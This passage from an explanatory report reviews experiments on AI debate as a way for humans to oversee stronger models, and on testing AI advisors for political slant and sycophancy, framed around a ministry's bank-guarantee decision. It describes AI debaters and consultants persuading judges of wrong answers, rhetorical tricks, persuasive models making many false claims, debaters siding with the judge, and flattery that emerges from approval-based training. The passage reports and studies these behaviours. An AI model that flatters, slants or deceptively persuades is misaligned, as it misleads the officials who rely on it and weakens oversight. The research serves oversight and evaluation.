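| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Most of this gap came from the mainstream judges, whom consultants often persuaded to abandon correct answers. These judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9 percent of consultancies and 8.6 percent of debates. Among skeptics, the advantage of debate was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

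The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so the skeptics were not especially wrong about these claims. The study shows that debate can help people who distrust the scientific consensus, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can correct a firm, specific false belief.

Judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but still not very useful. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25. The judges were most overconfident when they were most certain.

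### Why consultancy is a weak comparison

Consultancy resembles the way most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. But the consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, and few people would keep using an advisor that did that.

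The consultant is wrong half the time so that the judge starts with even odds, as in a debate between a right and a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues describe this setup as a worst case for a model trained on human approval, which might learn to defend false answers that people like. The design is a fair way to compare two procedures for dealing with an unreliable expert, but it gives a misleading estimate of how much a ministry would gain by replacing its advisor with a debate.

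Rahman and colleagues' results can be split to show how much the consultant's error rate matters. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time. When the consultant argued for the wrong one, they were right about 37 percent of the time. If an advisor is right with probability q, and people respond to its arguments as these judges did, their accuracy will be

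0.84 × q + 0.37 × (1 − q).

With q at 0.5, this gives about 60 percent, as in the experiment. With q at 0.7, it gives 70 percent, the same as debate. An advisor that was right 90 percent of the time would bring the judges to 79 percent, well above the debate result. For the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives a break-even point of roughly 86 percent. People would probably also trust an advisor more if they knew it was usually right, which would help consultancy further.

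These figures are not evidence for trusting an advisor whose error rate is unknown, or one that is generally accurate but dishonest on the question that matters. For the captured advisor in the bank case, the relevant figure is 37 percent.

Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody responds to it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these two differences, using an AI model as judge. In its "double consultancy", the judge reads a consultant's argument for each answer, but the consultants do not respond to each other.

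| | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. Rebuttal may have added something on the harder ones, where debate was 3.7 points ahead of double consultancy. None of the experiments with human judges compared debate with double consultancy, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from debaters exposing each other's errors.

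None of the experiments with human judges let consultants defend the answers they would have given on their own, as Elasky and colleagues did with AI judges.

### When the debaters have no text to quote

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with 507 human judges and no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between two statements, stated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges could not look anything up, and no software checked what the debaters wrote.

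Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. With 92 people, the margin of error on 57.6 percent is about 10 points, so the final score alone does not rule out guessing. The debate group also began 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. A quarter of the debate group switched answers. If they had switched at random, accuracy would still have risen by about 4 points, because more of the group started with a wrong answer than with a right one. The actual gain was four times that, so the debates probably did help.

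Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before a discussion. Across these groups and the main group, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but more reliable, and it puts the judges' final accuracy clearly above chance.

Most people who started with a false picture of the subject still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Carro and colleagues first asked a general question, such as whether humans have built working supersonic aircraft, and then a more specific one. In the main debate group, those who got the general question wrong chose the correct statement on the specific question 20 percent of the time before the debate and 44 percent after it.

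Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but with 89 people, the result was not clearly better than chance.

Some of the errors may be due to the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. One statement marked false was that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then gave up on it. Congress canceled funding for a supersonic airliner in 1971, so a well-informed judge could reasonably have hesitated to call the statement false.

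Carro and colleagues also showed the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that was not statistically significant. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72 to 48. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

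The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, and debate then lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent. A model told to play a skeptic may keep playing the role, so the result is a poor guide to how it would handle its own mistaken beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants did better than the participants themselves, with the largest gap being 78.5 to 70.1 percent. People are not always better judges of a debate than models.

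### Voting and discussion

A ministry could ask several people to judge the same debate. To estimate how much this would help, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes afterwards. The majority was right in 62.5 percent of groups. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3 percent.

This is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time will produce a correct majority 63 percent of the time. The people in these groups never met, so their errors could stay fairly independent. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups out of 72, too few to show that it is better than an ordinary vote.

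Confidence gave some indication of accuracy in this experiment. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone in the sample used for this analysis.

Discussion did not clearly improve participants' accuracy, but it left them more confident. In one condition, participants read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in group online chats for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose from 71 to 76.

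The participants had all read the same debate and could not consult other sources, so they had few new facts to offer each other. Discussion might help more in a ministry, where a lawyer and a bank supervisor would know different things.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a debater can win votes through style alone. They had AI models write debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The judges read only the debate.

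The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts that the side presented first
- verbosity, which adds words and supporting detail to make the same overall argument
- jargon, which borrows legal or forensic language
- fallacies, such as presenting two explanations as if no others were possible

The researchers applied each device sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing the innocent suspect. This produced 68 debates, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

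The devices moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (with a margin of error from about 3 to 14 points), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each was based on only about 75 people, and none was statistically significant by itself.

The researchers also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. They tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model shifted toward the side using the device and none shifted away. A randomly chosen piece of jargon would therefore have a smaller effect than the 8.6 points. A trained debater might have a larger one, since training would select far more thoroughly for whatever moves the judge.

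Only one side in each debate used a device. If both sides had learned to use the same devices, the effects might have partly canceled out. Even then, some devices might work better for the dishonest side, and this experiment was not designed to find them.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories. The culprits in the first pair may have been easier to identify. A ministry could avoid this problem by showing half its judges the debate in reverse order.

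Noticing the rhetoric offered some protection. Participants who correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device voted for that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants. But only 30 percent identified the side correctly, and people reported noticing biased arguments almost as often in debates that had none.

Overall, the judges were right about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Even those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, so giving confident votes more weight would not have helped here as it seemed to in Carro and colleagues' experiment. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people who gave other reasons.

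### Where debate has helped

The experiments used different questions and judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the judges' accuracy seems to depend heavily on the kind of evidence the debaters could show them. The figures below for Carro and colleagues combine the three debate groups.

| Experiment | What the debaters could show the judge | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
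|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of scientific sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Their own statements | 48% | 49% | 59% |
| Liu and colleagues | Facts from a detective story | – | – | 52% |

Judges did best when a debater could produce a passage that was certainly genuine and more or less answered the question. In the first experiments by Parrish and colleagues, quotations also helped judges, but arguments did not. In the detective debates, both sides used only true facts, and the judge had to work out which suspect those facts pointed to. Judges did barely better than chance at this task, which is closer to weighing a forecast about savers than to checking a quotation.

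Together, the studies are good evidence that debate helps people more than a single advocate who is wrong half the time, at least when the people judging lack facts that the debaters can supply. They also suggest that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs without hidden texts or verified quotations, though the gain in the one large test was only about 10 points. The evidence does not yet cover reasoning that the judges could not follow even with all the facts. None of the experiments trained AI debaters to persuade human judges, so they do not show how people would fare against a system trained to persuade them.

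## What the debate experiments imply for policy advice

In all of these experiments with human judges, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was right. The finance minister could guarantee all deposits or do nothing, but could also raise the insured limit, lend to the failing bank, or keep the banks closed on Monday. Debate therefore probably worked better in these experiments than it would in a ministry. When one of two answers is right, a judge can find it by spotting the flaw in the other, but a flaw in the case for the guarantee doesn't show that doing nothing is better. If four options are equally likely to be best and the debate covers only two, a judge who picks the better of the two 88 percent of the time will pick the best of the four only 44 percent of the time.

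In their October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues also made the debaters keep to opposing lines of argument, because they might otherwise have started to agree. A ministry would want to know if its advisors converged on the same position. The format that Elasky and colleagues tested would show this, because one model proposes its own answer and a critic is free to agree.

### When nobody has the answer key

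Researchers can tell whether debate is working because they know the right answers. A ministry wouldn't know them, so it might never find out that a debate had gone badly. Debaters may also behave differently when no one knows the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four AI models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then let each model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side when given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge.

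The models won more often when they defended the view they had given at the start. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was another language model, and the debaters may have won more often simply because it shared their moral views. On average, it gave the same verdict in about 85 percent of the debates on a question, regardless of who was arguing. When a different model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the quality of an argument doesn't show that the debater believes it.

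Debate is probably less useful for policy questions because they mix facts with values, so the verdict may depend mostly on what the judge already believed. Špecián thinks debates between models could expose selective use of evidence but don't do enough to bring out value judgments, and suggests adding written dissents that state the assumptions and trade-offs behind the advice.

### The judge's stake, staff and time

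The judges in the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the culprit. A minister has far more reason to get the answer right and a staff who can open the records a debater cites. Both advantages should make a real debate more accurate than a laboratory one.

But people with a stake in a question tend to have firm views on it. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, debate corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33 percent of those they held with high confidence. A minister who has opposed bailouts for twenty years is likely to be highly confident before hearing a debate about one.

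Sessions in that study took about 11 minutes, while the ministry has 11 hours and would have weeks for a less urgent decision. The extra time should help if the staff spend it checking evidence. Longer arguments are less likely to help, because further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges.

The gap in ability between debaters and judges is the most worrying difference. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to score about 91 percent, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game and at most 13.5 percent of the time in the other three. These rates fell further when the stronger system's advantage grew. Debate may therefore be the best of these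 methods and still fail about half the time. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but their debaters could quote a story that the judges would have understood if they had read it.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Being persuaded is poor evidence that a speaker is right if the speaker could have persuaded you of the opposite. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that after hearing a single AI consultant, judges changed their answer in about 164 of 448 sessions, 79 times to the right answer (48 percent) and 85 times to the wrong one. After a debate, they changed their answer in about 117 of 448 sessions, and 74 of those changes (63 percent) were to the right answer.

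AI systems are now better than expert humans at this kind of persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. In text conversations, they moved people an average of 8.3 points toward an assigned view on a 100-point scale, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

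The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to match human speed and message length. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

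An earlier study of 76,977 people suggests that training a model to persuade could make it less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

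No one argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They also concerned political opinions, so they can't show whether true answers are easier to argue for. But they do show that a large number of claims can persuade listeners who can't assess them, and the minister is in the same position as those listeners.

Chatbots are much less persuasive when they have to work their arguments into other conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly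 persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the others usually got only a brief aside. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Velez and colleagues also deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions, so a determined company's chatbot might be more persuasive.

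The result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations about holiday planning, but much less reassuring about advisors. A minister who asks whether to guarantee deposits has raised the subject and wants a long answer. Suspicion may offer little protection. People in the open conversations rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, yet it still changed their views.

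### A debate on the bank guarantee

Suppose the ministry can spare six officials as judges and two more to check evidence. The minister's chief of staff writes the question, "What should the state announce before the banks open?", and lists the options. The advisor may add an option but can't remove any. This arrangement is speculative, because researchers chose the questions in all the experiments.

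The staff then break the factual part of the decision into narrower questions and hold a separate debate on each. The minister decides how to weigh savers' losses against taxpayers'. Separating facts from values in this way is also conjecture, though the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to expect that debating values would help little. Four 15-minute debates would take a judge an hour, which leaves most of the night for checking.

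The advisor answers each question, and a system from another company critiques the answer but is allowed to agree with it. Elasky and colleagues' experiment supports this format when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, but nobody has tested it on policy. The case for using another company's system is a conjecture based on evidence that related models share mistakes. The staff tell neither system what the minister or the judges think, because the debaters in the 2025 study chose sides to suit the judge.

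Each turn is limited to 100 words and three factual claims, each with a source. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limits on length and speed made an AI less persuasive, but the idea that they would make judges more accurate is conjecture. A tight limit could also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

Before the judges vote, the two checkers open every source and mark each claim as confirmed or unconfirmed, a step supported by the experiments with verified quotations. Judges treat unconfirmed claims as unsupported, however plausible they sound. Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge a similar rule for mathematics. They told it to reject solutions that relied on advanced outside results without proving them, because the solver might cite results that don't exist. They did not test the rule separately, so its value here is conjecture.

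After the advisor's opening answer, the advisor and the critic write each turn without seeing the other's, so the staff can show the turns in either order. Three judges read the advisor first and three read the critic first. Experiments support balancing the order, although results differ on who benefits. The AI judge in the 2025 study favored the second speaker, while Liu and colleagues' human judges were more accurate when the side with the right answer spoke first. If the verdict depends on the reading order, the minister should disregard it.

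The judges write down a probability before and after the debate, and they vote before talking to each other. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment supports voting first, since discussion did not make people more accurate. Their tests with AI judges suggest how discussion could do harm. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time when they were free to disagree, and 54 percent of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus. Requiring a consensus also made the panels less accurate.

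The minister receives one page instead of talking to either system. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study offers some support for this, because conversations with an AI were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The idea that ministers would decide better from the page is conjecture. The following results are an invented example of what the page might contain.

| Question | "Yes" before debate | "Yes" after debate | What the checkers confirmed |
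|---|---|---|---|
| Has the bank pledged most of its bonds to other lenders? | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | The pledge contracts |
| Are fully insured savers leaving as fast as uninsured ones? | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | The payment records |
| Would the bank be solvent if its property loans recovered 10 percent less than it reports? | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | The loan records, but not the property values |
| Would an unlimited guarantee stop most withdrawals by Wednesday? | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Nothing that settles it |

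The minister can rely on the first two answers because documents support them. The last answer has almost as many votes, but argument alone persuaded the judges, so it should barely change the minister's estimate of what the guarantee would do. Below the table, the page has two additions, both of them conjecture. The first is the strongest remaining objection to the advisor's recommendation, an idea suggested by Špecián's proposal for written dissents. The second is how costly the guarantee would have to be before another option became better.

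### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested debate on officials making policy decisions. Špecián proposed comparing human and AI advisors in simulated assemblies and measuring forecasting performance and user satisfaction. Satisfaction would be a bad measure, because people can be pleased with advice that has misled them.

A better test would use past decisions whose outcomes are known but unfamiliar to the officials acting as judges, such as bank rescues in small, distant countries. Researchers would change the names and exclude any official who recognized a case. They would ask questions that later evidence settled, such as whether the bank was solvent on the night of the rescue and how much the government's guarantee had cost five years later.

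The AI systems might remember how the cases ended. That would ruin a test of their forecasting, but it could help here because a debater that remembers the outcome is a rough substitute for one that can foresee it. The rules would have to bar both sides from citing anything published after the decision. The test still would not show whether officials can judge reasoning too difficult for them to follow.

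Officials would work under one of four conditions: with the documents alone, with one AI advisor that gives its own answer, with separate arguments from two AI systems, or with a full debate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, each condition would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

independent judgments. If each official judged eight cases, the experiment would need at least 177 officials, and more if their errors on the same case were related.

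The researchers should also train some of the debaters to win over officials, because the existing experiments with human judges leave out this danger. They should score forecasts separately from questions that a document can settle, since debate may help with those questions but not with forecasts.

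## Measuring slant and flattery in an advisor's answers

Debate can expose a slanted argument only if the judges notice the slant. The staff can also test for slant directly by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the advisor's answer and seeing whether the answer changes. They don't need to know the right answer to do this, but they have to decide what would count as bias.

### What "unbiased" can mean

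Calling an advisor unbiased can mean that it treats opposing sides equally, gets contested facts right, doesn't favor its maker, or doesn't adjust its answers to please the person asking. These standards can conflict. Suppose the governing party claims that the country's last deposit guarantee cost taxpayers nothing, the opposition claims it cost 4 billion, and the audited accounts show 4 billion. If an advisor gives each claim a respectful paragraph, it treats the parties equally but misleads the minister it is advising in the governing party's favor. Reporting only the 4 billion would be accurate, but the advisor could then fail a test of equal treatment.

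*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) describes a similar conflict between two standards. One compares a model's picture of the world with the world as it is, and the other compares it with an ideal in which all groups are equal. If people in poorer countries have less schooling on average, a model that predicts this is unbiased by the first standard and biased by the second. Choi et al. prefer the first standard for international relations because states do behave differently. That standard also suits most of the minister's factual questions. Equal treatment makes more sense for value judgments, such as how to weigh savers against taxpayers, because no accounts can settle those.

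### How to run a paired-prompt test

The usual test for slant is to ask the same question twice with the names swapped. In the bank case, the staff could do it in five steps:

1. Write a question with a blank in it, such as "The ___ party proposes an unlimited deposit guarantee. Should parliament pass it?"
2. Fill the blank with each party's name and keep everything else the same.
3. Put each version to many fresh copies of the advisor.
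4. Remove the party names from the answers and have a grader score them, for example by whether they recommend the guarantee and how many risks they list.
5. Check whether the gap between the two versions is larger than chance would produce.

A single pair of answers shows very little. Suppose the advisor recommends the guarantee in 60 percent of runs, whichever party proposes it. A pair of answers, one to each version, will differ 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the staff would see a bias that doesn't exist. They would again need about 353 answers to each version for a good chance of detecting a real gap between 60 and 70 percent. Copies of the advisor can produce these in minutes.

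The same steps work for countries and companies. In another version of the test, the advisor argues for opposing positions, and the grader compares how well it helps each side.

### Political tests by the companies themselves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used this second version, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. A grader model judged whether both sides got equally detailed and well-supported help. It also recorded whether the answers mentioned opposing views and whether the model being tested refused to help.

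| Model | Maker | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic had a clear interest in the result because it sells Claude and trains it to be even-handed. It also used Claude as the grader. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

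When Anthropic had GPT-5 also grade responses to some of the prompts, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. This makes simple favoritism by Claude less likely, though models can share mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4's answers, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

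The comparison was also uneven. Claude ran with its system prompt, standing instructions that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect those instructions.

A high score doesn't show that a model's answers are true. The test rewards giving both sides similarly strong evidence, even when the real evidence favors one side. A model could also argue equally well for both parties and still recommend the same party's policy whenever someone asked it to choose.

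OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral wording, to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
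- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI wrote the standard, the questions and the model answers, and had spent years trying to reduce conservatives' complaints about ChatGPT, according to the news report *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT*.

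OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because people mostly ask ChatGPT about other things. If 1 percent of its answers concern politics, up to 1 percent of those could be biased under this estimate.

An independent experiment suggests that trying to look neutral can make advice worse. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Sho Miyazaki and a co-author found that models designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeated political claims instead of evaluating them. They also note that news organizations that scrutinize politicians increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites remain open. An advisor could therefore treat both parties identically and still give the minister mostly campaign material.

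*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contains three questions a ministry could ask before relying on any of these scores: what does the company claim, what did it test, and does the test support the claim? Anthropic's test supports the claim that in late 2025 Claude gave similar help to both sides of US political disputes when answering single short prompts. It doesn't show that Claude would give a finance minister in another country unbiased advice over a long conversation.

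### Advice to different countries

Foreign policy tests usually change which country the model advises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two such tests with Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Scale AI had a commercial interest in showing that governments need such tests. In June 2025, between the first test and the second, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI. Both tests included Meta's Llama models.

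For the first test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios and swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Models also chose heavy intervention less often when they had a middle option, so whoever writes the minister's list of options can influence the advice.

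The second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 versions of 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. A government's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how often it is advised to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

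Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might reflect a prejudice about North Korea or a reasonable judgment about a state with weak conventional forces. Jensen and colleagues say their design can't distinguish the two, because no answer key exists. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested models in simulated military crises, likewise offers no baseline for acceptable behavior.

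The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A leader who asks such a question once may get an answer that is little more than chance, and should at least see how the answers are distributed across repeated runs.

Choi and colleagues tried to supply the missing baseline from UN Security Council records. In one test, they asked models to vote as one of the five permanent members on 66 resolutions that had failed, then compared the answers with the real votes. In another, they falsely told models that resolutions that had passed were vetoed, and asked who had cast the veto. Across five tests, the four models tended to portray Britain, France and the United States as more supportive than the baselines did, and China and Russia as more opposed.

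The voting test is more convincing than the false veto test because it compares each country with its own record. In the false veto test, the models mostly blamed Russia, but Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a well-informed diplomat might have guessed the same.

### Favor to the home government or the maker

These tests show little sign that models favor their home governments. ERNIE and GLM both come from Chinese companies but are at opposite ends of the nuclear ranking. One of the four models in the Security Council tests was Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the overall pattern was unfavorable to China. However, a government that wanted to slant a model would probably start with the subjects it cares about most. Researchers have begun to test those subjects, and *Poli-Bias* (2026) cites a study that questions models about Taiwan's sovereignty in two languages.

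None of the tests above measures whether an advisor favors the company that made it. Anthropic's results offer slight evidence that Claude doesn't, since Claude as grader gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher marks than Claude. But grading essays is very different from advising an official on how to regulate Anthropic.

A ministry could run a test by asking what fine a company should pay for a particular data leak, changing only the company's name. Suppose an advisor from company A recommends 40 million for A and 60 million for B. This could be favoritism, or the advisor may know that A has a better safety record. If an advisor from a third company recommends 55 million for A and 60 million for B, A's record may explain 5 million of the 20 million gap, and the other 15 million is suspicious.

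This test would miss a bias that all AI companies share. To look for that, the staff could put a drug company in the same story and see whether every advisor becomes stricter.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is the bias most likely to reach a leader, because it can arise without anyone planning it. Developers commonly show people two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict these choices. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. As the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* explains, people give higher ratings to answers that match their beliefs, so the model learns to agree with them.

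Training can turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong tendency. Suppose that 55 percent of the time, raters who can't check the facts prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them to a right one that doesn't. The agreeable answer then earns the higher rating on average, so the model can score best by giving it nearly every time, rather than 55 percent of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively sycophantic. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, according to a TechTarget article on sycophancy and leaders. One user complained that after an hour of conversation the model insisted he was a messenger from God, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

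That model was an extreme case, but TechTarget also describes a 2026 study in *Science* that found the same tendency in 11 leading models. They endorsed users' conduct 49 percent more often than people did. If people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have approved in about 60. Sycophantic answers made participants surer that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts, yet participants rated these answers more highly and trusted the model more. A ministry that chose its advisor by asking officials which one they liked would therefore tend to pick a flattering one.

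Leaders already hear less disagreement than most people, because subordinates hold back and aides settle on a preferred answer in advance. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A president who discounts praise from an aide seeking promotion may still trust it from a machine, which has no obvious reason to flatter.

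Flattery makes an advisor's agreement nearly useless as evidence. Suppose a minister is 70 percent sure of a view and asks an advisor that agrees with right views 90 percent of the time and with wrong ones 20 percent of the time. If the advisor agrees, the minister can be 91 percent sure. But if the advisor is a flatterer that agrees with right views 95 percent of the time and with wrong ones 80 percent of the time, its agreement should raise the minister's confidence only to 73 percent. Its rare disagreement is much more informative and should lower it to 37 percent.

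Leaders can only partly correct for flattery they know about. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. For example, if an advisor always adds 10 points to its estimates, a minister can subtract them. But if it gives the same soothing answer whether the risk is 40 percent or 60, the minister can't tell from the answer which it is.

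In the model, the distortion does the most damage when people's hopes differ from their beliefs. For example, a flattering advisor could talk a minister who hates bailouts out of a correct suspicion that the banks need one.

### What the staff can do about flattery

The simplest precaution is to hide the minister's view from the advisor. Carro and colleagues' AI debaters rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. OpenAI's finding that its models showed little bias on neutrally worded questions also supports this precaution.

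The way a user words a prompt can shift sycophancy by 24 points, according to TechFeed's summary of the TechTarget article. Dewey Labs put 125 questions to GPT-5 and found that leading wording changed the answer in 55 percent of cases. When users pushed back, the model gave in completely 20 percent of the time. Dewey Labs tests AI answers for client organizations, so it benefits from alarming results, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, an official should not begin by telling the advisor what the minister thinks.

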